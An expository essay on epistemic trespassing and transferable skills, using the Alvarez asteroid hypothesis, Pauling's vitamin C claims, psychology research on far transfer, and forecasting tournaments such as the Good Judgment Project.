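# Transferable skills and the credibility of claims outside one's own field

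## What it means for a skill to carry over to another field

Experts often make claims about subjects they never trained in, as when a physicist writes about fossils or a statistician about a drug trial. The usual justification is that some general skill from their own field also works in the new one. A transferable competence is a skill learned in one field that can improve judgment in another. Philosophers use the term *epistemic trespassing* for cases where an expert makes claims about another subject without the competence it requires. They disagree about how common this is and how an onlooker could recognise it.

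Two Nobel laureates had very different results when they worked outside their fields. One of them, Luis Alvarez, won the 1968 physics prize for his work on the hydrogen bubble chamber, a particle detector. His son Walter, a geologist, was studying a layer of clay that settled when the dinosaurs died out. He wanted to know whether it had formed gradually or suddenly. According to Physics Today's *Walter Alvarez*, Luis suggested testing the clay for iridium, an element that falls to Earth from space at a low but measurable rate. The clay contained far too much iridium to have built up slowly at that rate, and in 1980 the team proposed that an asteroid had struck. White (2021), in *Origins of the asteroid-impact hypothesis*, remembers conferences where people ridiculed and insulted the team because a physicist had dared to intrude on geologists' turf. Other researchers have since confirmed the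 iridium finding many times. According to Hiscott (2021), in *Life beyond the Nobel*, the impact is now the generally accepted explanation of the extinction, though a few geologists still dissent.

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, came to believe that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. With the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, he reported on patients who seemed to live longer when they took it. The *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* lists the flaws in this evidence: it was retrospective and unblinded, and the patients may have been short of vitamin C to begin with. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic then compared 10 grams of oral vitamin C, over two hundred times the daily allowance of the 1970s, with a placebo and found no significant difference. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* records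 the bitter public quarrel that followed between Pauling and Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic, with accusations of misconduct and incompetence on both sides.

### Enough evidence and enough skill

Both men were experts, but it is hard to say in what. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field by a set of questions, so a field may be far narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has, at a given time, enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and the skills needed to evaluate that evidence well. By this definition, expertise doesn't require a title, a post or correct views. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

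On this account, an outsider can fall short by lacking the evidence, the skill, or both. This happens more easily than the famous cases suggest, because many questions are what Ballantyne calls *hybridized*, meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is the question the Alvarez team took up, what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Answering it draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, among other fields, so by that standard the geologists at White's conferences were partly outsiders too. A question can be hybridized even when only one discipline is working on it, so people may trespass for years without noticing.

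Ballantyne sees two respectable responses for someone who does notice. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, or they can retreat to a narrower question that they can answer using only their own field. Anyone who does neither and stays confident needs to justify that confidence.

### The transfer defence

An outsider might defend a claim about another field in three ways. The first is to say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is fair to say of astrology. The second is to say that the home field's evidence already settles the matter. The third, the transfer defence, is to say that the outsider's skills also work in the new field. Ballantyne expects this defence to be among the most common.

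The argument that a skill carries over to another field has more steps than people usually give it. If judging the new field's evidence takes a skill the outsider already has, the outsider meets that field's skill threshold without having trained there. But expertise also has an evidence threshold, and even a very general skill doesn't supply the evidence. The outsider must have gathered that separately and must have some reason to think it is enough. Ballantyne's example of someone who considers only the skills is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who could not see what expertise philosophers of religion might have that a scientist would lack. Even if Dawkins is right about the skills, it doesn't follow that he has read the philosophers' arguments.

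Ballantyne also doubts that outsiders can often show that they have the skills a new field requires, for two reasons. First, they have no track record in that field, and success in their own is weak evidence, since experiments on the transfer of learning show that even slight changes of setting can stop people from applying a skill. If a classical pianist claims to play bebop without having studied it, it is sensible to ask for a demonstration. Second, people need knowledge of a field to apply general skills to it. "Consider alternative explanations" is excellent advice, but in Pauling's case one alternative was that the patients had a vitamin deficiency, and a person has to know something about the patients to think of that.

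In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think outsiders almost always lack a feel for whom to defer to, how far to defer, and when to be careful about dissenting. This feel is largely know-how that comes from long experience in a field, so outsiders cannot get much of it from reading the literature.

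Ballantyne allows an exception. If experts know at the outset that two fields share a deep structure, meaning that their problems have the same form despite different subject matter, they may take this as a good sign that their skills will transfer. Alvarez's suggestion fits this description well, because a substance that builds up at a known rate can be used to measure elapsed time in clay as well as in a laboratory. But someone has to understand the geology to be sure that a geological problem has the familiar form, and Alvarez, a physicist, had the help of a geologist in his family. Ballantyne's general advice is similar. An answer becomes more reasonable if a colleague from the other field can test it and finds that it sounds right.

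### When anyone can check

The argument from track records is weaker than it looks, because people use a track record as a substitute when they can't inspect the work itself. If the audience can hear that the pianist plays jazz well, his lack of a history in jazz no longer matters.

Some scientific claims can be tested soon, by a method that doesn't depend on who made them. A missing track record isn't a reason to reject such a claim and affects only how much to believe it before the test. The 1980 paper by Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues is an example. Few laboratories in 1979 could measure iridium at the low concentrations involved, but the result didn't depend on which laboratory measured it or whether a physicist was qualified to ask the question. The paper also made a prediction that others could check: if the boundary clay came from dust thrown into the stratosphere, its chemical composition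 should differ from that of the clay mixed into the limestones of the periods before and after. The compositions differed markedly.

A check often covers only part of a claim. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's proposal that lay people can judge experts by their past predictions, since success is sometimes visible even to those who don't understand how the expert achieved it. Levy replies that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but still has only the mechanic's word that the old ones needed replacing.

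### Who draws the boundary

The argument so far assumes that insiders are worth deferring to, which the economics writer Noah Smith disputes. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* he objects that communities of experts mostly certify one another, so a group can occupy a field without having the expertise it claims. His examples are string theory, whose promises of testability went unfulfilled for decades, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members cited one another and won Nobel prizes for models that, in Smith's view, bore little resemblance to the economy. Chemists can demonstrate their expertise by producing useful results and explaining to a stranger how to repeat them, but literature and religion have no such test. Smith also complains, fairly, that Ballantyne counts the harm trespassers do and leaves out the good, such as the brewer W. S.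 Gosset's contributions to statistics.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Ballantyne's account. He defines expertise by evidence and skill, and says that everyday talk of "experts" mostly reflects social standing, so a squatter in Smith's sense is not an expert in Ballantyne's. But the outsider still has to tell a sound field from an unsound one, and Ballantyne warns that people find it easy to call a field degenerate but hard to be right about it.

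Smith's examples suggest how outsiders can challenge a field. The critics who exposed the weaknesses of string theory and freshwater economics were, he says, mostly scholars from adjacent fields, such as the physicist Lee Smolin and the economist Paul Krugman, who already had much of the local knowledge. Levy would have outsiders show that the field as a whole has a bad record, not just a few of its members. That standard seems about right. It means that how much outsiders should respect a field's boundary depends on how often its members have had to face results they didn't control. Even if a field lacks real expertise, that doesn't prove its critic right, because both can be wrong.

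### Believing something and saying it

An outsider who is overconfident in private may mislead nobody else, but once they speak, listeners may take their professional title as a guarantee. Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), holds that any good account of why trespassing is wrong must include the trespasser's real expertise. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts who testify outside their field should say so if the audience could mistake their words for expert testimony. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, thinks this is too weak for a courtroom and would bar such testimony altogether. His example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard in 1988. The prosecution's experts on HIV included a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who testified that spit could transmit the virus. Spit cannot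 transmit HIV, but the jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder. A ban on outsiders giving their own verdicts would still let them repeat what experts in the field have found. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, argue that the division of labour in science makes second-hand assertion by experts inevitable and frequent.

### How large a claim

The surgeon at the Weeks trial knew more medicine than the jurors, as Satta grants. That was a reason to give the surgeon's word extra weight on some medical matters, but the transmission of viruses was well outside them. A *licence* is a reason of this kind to give an outsider's claim more weight than an uninformed person's, and it covers only some claims. Four things an outsider may do require progressively stronger licences, and the vitamin C affair can illustrate all four.

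Asking a question requires the least expertise in the other field. Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate matters on which they should not hold confident opinions. A chemist who asked, around 1970, whether anyone had tried gram doses of vitamin C against cancer would have taken a little of the doctors' time and might have started something useful.

Sometimes logic is enough to point out an error in another field. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could catch eminent Athenians in contradictions without trespassing on their crafts. More often, the critic needs some knowledge of the field. The Mayo trials gave vitamin C only by mouth, whereas Cameron and Pauling's patients had started with it intravenously. *Vitamin C in the Management of Thyroid Cancer* puts the highest blood concentration from oral doses at 250 micromoles per litre, and from intravenous doses at up to 30 millimoles per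 litre, roughly a hundred times as much. A critic who knew how poorly the gut absorbs large doses could have correctly said that the trials had not tested the whole treatment, but that would not have shown that the treatment worked. The same review, from 2024, reports that nobody has yet definitively shown an effect on cancer, because there have been almost no large late-stage trials.

An outsider who states a probability has to account for everything that bears on the outcome, including evidence they have never heard of. A single result also rarely shows whether the probability was a good one, since things with a 20 per cent chance do happen, so the outsider's missing track record matters again. An outsider can claim less by making the claim conditional, for example by saying that if the physiologists are right about absorption, then the oral trials leave the intravenous question open. Ballantyne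 counts such claims as part of the speaker's own field.

To recommend a policy, the outsider needs the probability and also some grasp of what the measure costs, whom it might hurt and what people would do otherwise. Policy questions are nearly always hybridized, meaning that they call for expertise from more than one field. Levy notes that an expert on the evolution of viruses will typically lack the competence to judge whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Pauling's advocacy of vitamin C as a cancer treatment was also a recommendation of this kind, and chemistry covered only a small part of it. This ordering of tasks by the expertise they require is rough, since finding the flaw in a long technical proof can take more training than making a sensible guess at whether the proof is sound.

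Anyone weighing an outsider's claim therefore has to find out which skill carried over, what local knowledge the claim also needed, how somebody else could check it, and how far it went beyond the skill. The Alvarez team does well on the first three. Its skills were reasoning from a rate and measuring minute traces of an element. Two nuclear chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, brought the second skill, and Walter Alvarez brought the geology. The team still had a gap in its local knowledge. In LBL (1979), the Berkeley laboratory's own account, Alvarez says he later learned that the idea was twenty-five years old and that somebody had already carried it out. Other laboratories could repeat the measurement, which showed that the clay was rich in iridium. But the team also claimed that an asteroid had brought the iridium and had killed the dinosaurs. Most vertebrate palaeontologists accepted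 the impact but resisted the claim about the dinosaurs, which measuring iridium could not settle. Linda Hall Library's *Walter Alvarez* points out that testing the whole hypothesis took a far wider range of expertise than half a dozen scientists could have had.

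## Whether training in reasoning transfers to unfamiliar subjects

The transfer defence depends on the claim that people who learn to reason well about one subject will also reason better about others. Psychologists have been testing this claim for more than a century and still disagree. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. Sala and Gobet (2017) argue in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that later evidence supports this, and call far transfer "a chimera". But Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* that about 25 minutes of training in statistics improved people's reasoning about matters as different as slot machines and the choice of a college. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the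 experiments trained people in very different things.

### What counts as far

Near transfer is the use of a skill in a situation much like the one where the person learned it, as when a driver uses a new model of car. Far transfer is its use in a very different situation. Situations can differ in many ways at once. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame much of the century-long disagreement about transfer on researchers who compared "apples and oranges". They describe nine dimensions along which studies of transfer can differ.

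Three of the nine dimensions concern content: what the person learned (a fixed procedure or a general principle), what improvement the researcher looks for (speed, accuracy or a better choice of approach), and what the task demands of memory (only carrying out a skill on request, or recalling it unprompted and recognising that it applies). The other six concern context: the subject matter, the physical place, the time since learning, the purpose (a class exercise or a practical job), the social setting (alone or in a group) and the modality, such as speech or writing.

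In Barnett and Ceci's scheme, a physicist who takes up palaeontology has moved far in subject matter and perhaps thirty years in time, but hardly at all in purpose, since both jobs are research. A single yes or no on far transfer would be useless to that physicist. Barnett and Ceci think even a single average effect size is misguided. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but the conditions that matter for many important questions remain untested. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (2026) still reports little agreement on when skills generalise, partly because researchers in different areas mean different things by "context".

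### The general and the tumour

Of the nine dimensions, the demand on memory may matter most to an expert in a new field, because nobody tells them which parts of their knowledge apply. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, measured how much being told can help.

They used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour, and a doctor has a ray that can destroy it. At high intensity the ray also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity it harms neither the tissue nor the tumour. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up.

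Before seeing this puzzle, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The story has the same deep structure as the puzzle, though it has nothing to do with medicine.

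In one experiment, with 143 undergraduates, the researchers told the readers that the story might give them some hints. Of those who read about the fortress, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. A third group read a version with the same solution but a different problem, in which the general sends the same groups down the same roads to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. In this group, 49 per cent proposed the rays. So people were using the similarity between the two problems as well as copying the general's manoeuvre.

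A later experiment tested whether students would use the fortress story without a hint. Students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour puzzle. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it, compared with 3 of 15 who got no hint. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so possibly only one of the 15 noticed the connection. Both groups could recall about three-quarters of the fortress story's details, so the others had not forgotten it.

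These groups were tiny, and the result was less dramatic in a further experiment with no distracting stories, where 43 per cent found the solution before the hint and 76 per cent had found it by the end. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that, across the whole series, including later studies, roughly 10 per cent of people succeed with no story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and another 50 per cent after the hint.

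Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that to succeed before the hint, a person has to notice that the story is relevant and then apply it, whereas after the hint they only have to apply it. On Pedone's figures, about 80 per cent of people could apply the story, but about five in eight of those did not notice its relevance without the hint, even though they had read it minutes earlier. It would be optimistic to expect better from someone who learned a principle in graduate school and next needs it decades later in another discipline, although a principle that a person has practised for years may come to mind more easily than a story read once.

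### Brain training and the dispute over music

The most discouraging evidence about far transfer comes from programmes that aim to improve the mind in general, through memory exercises, video games, chess or music lessons. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 1,555 effects from 332 samples and 21,968 people. Each effect is the trained group's improvement minus the control group's, in standard deviations.

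The effect of training can look larger than it is for two reasons. First, if the control group does nothing special, the trained group may improve simply because its members expect to. The researchers therefore also analysed separately the studies with active controls, in which the control group did some other demanding activity. Second, journals tend to publish small studies when the results are striking. One way to correct for this is to plot each study's effect against its standard error, fit a line, and read off the predicted effect at a standard error of zero.

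| Training and outcome | Samples (all studies) | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, memory tasks (near transfer) | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, other abilities (far transfer) | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, other abilities (far transfer) | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

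The near-transfer effect became smaller but remained, while the far-transfer effect disappeared. Differences between programmes were no larger than chance would produce, which helps explain why single experiments so often disagreed. The typical group had about 20 people, but a reliable test for an effect of 0.3 would need groups of about 175.

Sala and colleagues admit that choosing a correction involved some judgment. When the standard method found no clear positive effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule favors a finding of no effect, but it can't account for much of the result, because active controls alone, with no correction for publication bias, had already reduced the estimate for far transfer to 0.03 or 0.04.

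Music is the most disputed kind of training. Trained musicians do better than novices on intelligence tests, and some experiments have reported that lessons raise children's scores. Sala and Gobet found an average benefit of 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special and 0.03 when it had another activity. They think that able children are more likely to take up music and do well at it, and that the lessons don't make them more able. In 2019, a group of 48 researchers objected to judging different kinds of training together, since each may have its own effects. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that they tested this hypothesis and found no real variation in effects. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the music data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remains. Even if they are right, the benefit is far too small to be much of a guide to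 a musician's judgment on another subject.

These findings don't show that statistics or any other method of reasoning stays in the field where a person learned it. Brain-training studies test whether exercise can strengthen a general capacity, such as working memory, and so improve everything that depends on it. Trainees learn nothing they could write down and use elsewhere. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* defines far transfer as transfer between tasks that have no overt strategy in common. Someone who learns that small samples vary more than large ones has learned an overt strategy that different tasks can share. Sala and Gobet advise schools to concentrate on subject matter rather than general principles, but their experiments don't justify that advice, because chess lessons and memory drills don't teach general principles.

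### Teaching a rule

A well-known puzzle shows what such a rule can do. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Which will have more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies born are boys? When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students this in 1972, more than half said the two would be about the same.

Suppose each baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. The small hospital has more than 60 per cent boys when at least 10 of 15 babies are boys. The probability of that is about 15 per cent, so it should happen on about 55 days a year. The large hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of just under 7 per cent, or about 25 days a year. The calculation does not depend on medicine, and the same rule, the law of large numbers, explains why batting averages are more extreme in the first week of the season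 than at the end.

Fong and colleagues tested whether people could learn the law of large numbers in one setting and use it in others. Their main experiment had 347 participants, most of them women from the New Jersey suburbs and the rest high-school students. One group read four pages about sampling and watched the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70 per cent were blue. The typical error in the proportion of blue in a sample of size *n* is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), or 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for twenty-five. A second group instead studied three worked examples, all about objectively measurable matters, and a third group had both kinds of training. Of the two comparison groups, one had no training and the other had only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example.

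Everyone then wrote answers to a set of everyday problems, 15 of which called for the law of large numbers. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. A good answer points out that Keith is relying on a handful of trials. The scorer did not know which training each writer had received.

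| Group | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42% | 54% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples all dealt with things people can measure, but they helped just as much with problems about obvious games of chance and about personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college.

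The kind of problem still made a large difference to whether people thought of using statistics. Across all the groups, they reasoned statistically in 75 per cent of their answers about obviously random events, 48 per cent of those about measurable matters such as sport, and only 33 per cent of those about personal impressions. But when they did reason statistically, they did it about equally well in all three. Gick and Holyoak likewise found that the difficulty was mostly in noticing that a method applied, rather than in using it. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) concludes that people are more likely to think statistically when they can see what the sample is and how it was drawn, when the role of chance is plain, or when their culture expects statistical reasoning about that sort of event.

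The trained groups had some help in applying the lesson. Their test booklets mentioned that the law of large numbers might be useful in many of the problems, a hint much like Gick and Holyoak's, and they took the test straight after the lesson. The hint can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who had the definition and a brief example did hardly better than people who had nothing. Fong and colleagues also found that people with several years of statistical training analysed everyday problems much better than people with less, although those who choose to study statistics for years may have been different to begin with. In the last experiment, the researchers telephoned students from a statistics course for what seemed to be a survey about sport, and found signs that the course had improved the students' answers even there.

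Truong (2022) repeated a 1989 experiment on another rule. In the "Linda problem", people read a description of a woman who sounds politically active, and many then judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The 1989 experiment found that people make this error less often after training with Venn diagrams, which show that the overlap of two circles is never bigger than either circle. Truong found the same, even after disguising the purpose of the training and allowing for differences between individuals. This is one master's thesis about one error, but it is encouraging that the effect persisted when the purpose was disguised.

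### Psychologists, chemists and logicians

If short lessons can do this much, years of graduate study might do more, and the effect should depend on what the students learn. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the start of their training and two years into it. They tested the students on three kinds of everyday problems: statistical problems, problems about confounded variables (where two possible causes occur together), and problems in the logic of "if … then" statements. Training in psychology and medicine produced large improvements on the first two kinds. Training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about "if … then" statements, while training in chemistry improved none of the three.

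The chemists were presumably as clever and hard-working as the others. The most likely explanation is that psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from people who vary, with causes that are hard to separate, while chemists can usually purify the sample and run the reaction again. This is somewhat relevant to Linus Pauling, a chemist whose evidence for vitamin C came from patients who differed from their comparison group in more than the vitamin. A study of graduate students can't show how Pauling reasoned, but it does suggest that a distinguished career in a hard science is weak evidence of skill with confounded variables, and that it is more useful to ask what kind of evidence someone has worked with than how difficult their subject is.

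How well people apply a rule of logic can depend on what the rule is about, even though formal logic ought to be the most transferable subject, since its rules apply to everything. The standard test is a puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Most people get it wrong. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. But Fong and colleagues mention in their review of this research that people have no trouble when the rule is that a sealed envelope must have a 50-lire stamp on it.

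Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that a semester of introductory logic made almost no difference to performance on the Wason selection task. Studying advanced mathematics helps a little more. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis (2013) followed English sixth-formers for a year and found that those who took mathematics improved more at rejecting invalid inferences than those who took literature. The mathematics students also became less willing to accept the valid inference from "if A then 4" and "not 4" to "not A". People need this inference in the selection task to see that they must turn over the card showing a 7.

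Generality alone doesn't seem to be enough for a rule to transfer to unfamiliar subjects. The law of large numbers and the rules for conditionals are both abstract, but percentages, scores and repeated trials are signs that the law of large numbers may apply. Everyday situations rarely contain signs that the rules for conditionals apply. When they do, as with a postal regulation that somebody might break, people often reason correctly without having taken a course.

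### Historians outside their period

Most experts who speak outside their field bring habits, such as a way of reading evidence, rather than a tidy rule. Sam Wineburg (1991) observed how some of these habits transfer. He gave eight historians and eight high-school seniors the same documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the opening fight of the American War of Independence, and asked them to think aloud. The historians tended to look first at who had written a document and when. They compared the accounts and tried to place them in the circumstances of the time. The students mostly read each document from top to bottom for information, much as they would read a textbook.

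Only some of the historians specialised in American history. The others worked on different places and periods, but they questioned their sources in the same way, so they read them better than the students did, even students who had studied the Revolution more recently. They did less well than the Americanists, who knew enough about the colonies to see what a particular phrase or omission might mean. With only sixteen people, the study is closer to a careful description than a measurement. It also compares specialities within a single discipline, where the sources and standards of proof are broadly alike. Even there, historians working outside their period knew to ask who had written a source and why, but often lacked the knowledge to answer.

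### When people transfer too much

Unlike the students who missed the link between the fortress and the tumour, experts who make the transfer defence have already noticed a resemblance between their own field and the new one. But that resemblance may be false or incomplete. Educational psychologists use the term *overzealous transfer* for applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit.

In one of the tumour experiments, students had to think of their own plans for capturing the fortress before they tried the medical puzzle. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, and ten of these later suggested spreading the radiation over time. Only three of the other twenty-one students did so. The plan is reasonable for an army, but it doesn't help the patient, because a ray that follows the same path each time will affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.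 The students were told to write down even the ideas they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

Even a good analogy can do harm by narrowing the solutions people consider. Students who read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.17 alternatives, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Only 2 per cent of those who read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28 per cent of those who did not. One participant in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution so much that it was hard to think of others. An expert who has had far more practice with a favourite method may have the same trouble.

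Fong and colleagues also anticipated this problem and included three questions with large but badly biased samples, to see whether newly trained people would misuse the law of large numbers. The magazine *Literary Digest* relied on such a sample in 1936, when it collected more than two million replies to a poll and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. The law of large numbers applies to random samples, and a person had to know something about who received the magazine's ballots and who returned them to see that this sample wasn't random.

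The skills with the best evidence behind them are therefore rather modest. They are rules that a person can state, with recognisable signs of when to use them, such as a percentage from a small sample, a comparison between groups that differ in several ways, or a detailed story that seems more probable than a vaguer one. Much of forecasters' training consists of such rules. There is little evidence that chess, music or memory exercises improve judgment elsewhere, and not much more that a general course in logic does. The chemistry students' results suggest that being clever or eminent does not make up for not knowing the rules. A person who has learned them can ask how many patients were in the trial of an unfamiliar drug, and may be right that there were too few. If there were enough, they will still need somebody who knows the disease to tell them whether those were the right patients.

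## Generalist forecasters compared with subject experts

Forecasting tournaments directly test whether good judgment carries over from one subject to another. Organisers ask people with different backgrounds the same questions about the future, then compare how accurate their forecasts were. Generalists in these contests answer questions from many fields, most of which they have no specialist training in. The best known are the superforecasters, chosen for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Where generalists and experts have competed on roughly equal terms, they have come out about level. The study behind the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 per cent made a different comparison.

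### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

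Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they really think. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the weather itself, which no forecaster can remove. The term before it is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 90 per cent adds 0.04 to the average score. Squaring makes the penalty for small errors tiny, which is a problem when the questions are about rare disasters. A forecast of 1 per cent when the true chance is 3 per cent adds only 0.0004, although it is wrong by a factor of three.

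Some tournaments use an older version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Percentage comparisons are the same under both versions. In this literature, "30 per cent better" means a Brier score 30 per cent lower.

### Selection, training and teams

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. Five university-based teams gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. The organisers looked for questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 per cent, and the typical question stayed open for less than three months. The Good Judgment Project,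 led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament.

The project's volunteers were generalists but not representative of the public. Recruits needed a degree and took about two hours of tests. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 743 people studied were above average in both intelligence and political knowledge.

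Each season the Good Judgment Project named its most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next season. If they had mostly been lucky, their accuracy should then have fallen back towards the average. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70 per cent kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between people's accuracy in successive years was 0.65. This is good evidence of a lasting skill, at least on questions of this kind.

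Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, tested how much selecting superforecasters improved a crowd's accuracy under two ways of combining opinions. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and an algorithm combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On 136 questions in the final season, 139 superforecasters in the poll scored 0.156 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, against 0.203 for 430 ordinary forecasters. In the market, 122 superforecasters scored 0.173, against 0.215 for 404 ordinary ones. Overall, the superforecasters' crowds were about 21 per cent more accurate, despite being less than a third of the size. Some of this advantage probably came from experience and motivation, because 62 per cent of the ordinary forecasters had only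 joined that season, while the superforecasters had already competed and the project had been flying them to workshops.

Training had a smaller effect, but the evidence for it is better in one respect, because the project chose at random who received it. The module took about an hour and taught people to start with how often the event had happened in a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. The project estimated that training improved Brier scores by between 6 and 11 per cent, depending on the year. According to Kokotajlo, when trained forecasters noted which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast, only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with accuracy. Like the law of large numbers in Fong and colleagues' experiments, this is a rule people can state and apply to almost any subject.

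Some forecasters worked in teams, where they could share information and argue about their reasons. Estimates of the benefit range from about 10 per cent, in Pharmacy Times' account of the research, to 23 per cent, a figure quoted by Kokotajlo. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit the project's success to training, teams and selection. A later re-analysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, estimates each person's underlying ability from their forecasting choices. It disputes the conclusions about training and teams because the original analysis did not control for differences of method. The case for selection rests on separate evidence that people's scores were stable over several years.

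Superforecasters still used local knowledge. For a question about the South China Sea, for example, they read about the region. The best forecasters also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often. The skill they carried from one subject to another was largely the ability to find out quickly what they needed to know and decide how much weight to give it. This works well when the relevant facts are public and the question closes in a few months.

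### The 30 per cent claim

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". People who repeat the claim usually cite a later, unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the programme, and his colleagues.

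Goldstein and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One set came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which analysts with security clearances traded on the answers. The other came from "All Surveys Logit", a prediction poll that was the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method for these questions. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and the poll 0.15, a difference of 34.7 per cent.

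The two sides differed in how their forecasts were processed as well as in who made them. The poll's algorithm used only recent forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records and high scores on psychological tests. It then *extremised* the result, moving the combined probability further from 50 per cent. The analysts' market made none of these adjustments. Forecasts are extremised because each forecaster usually has only part of the available information. If several people have different grounds for thinking an event 70 per cent likely, somebody who knew all their grounds would be more confident than any of them. Atanasov and colleagues give the formula *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* set at 1.5 for ordinary teams in the final season, which turns 70 per cent into 78 per cent.

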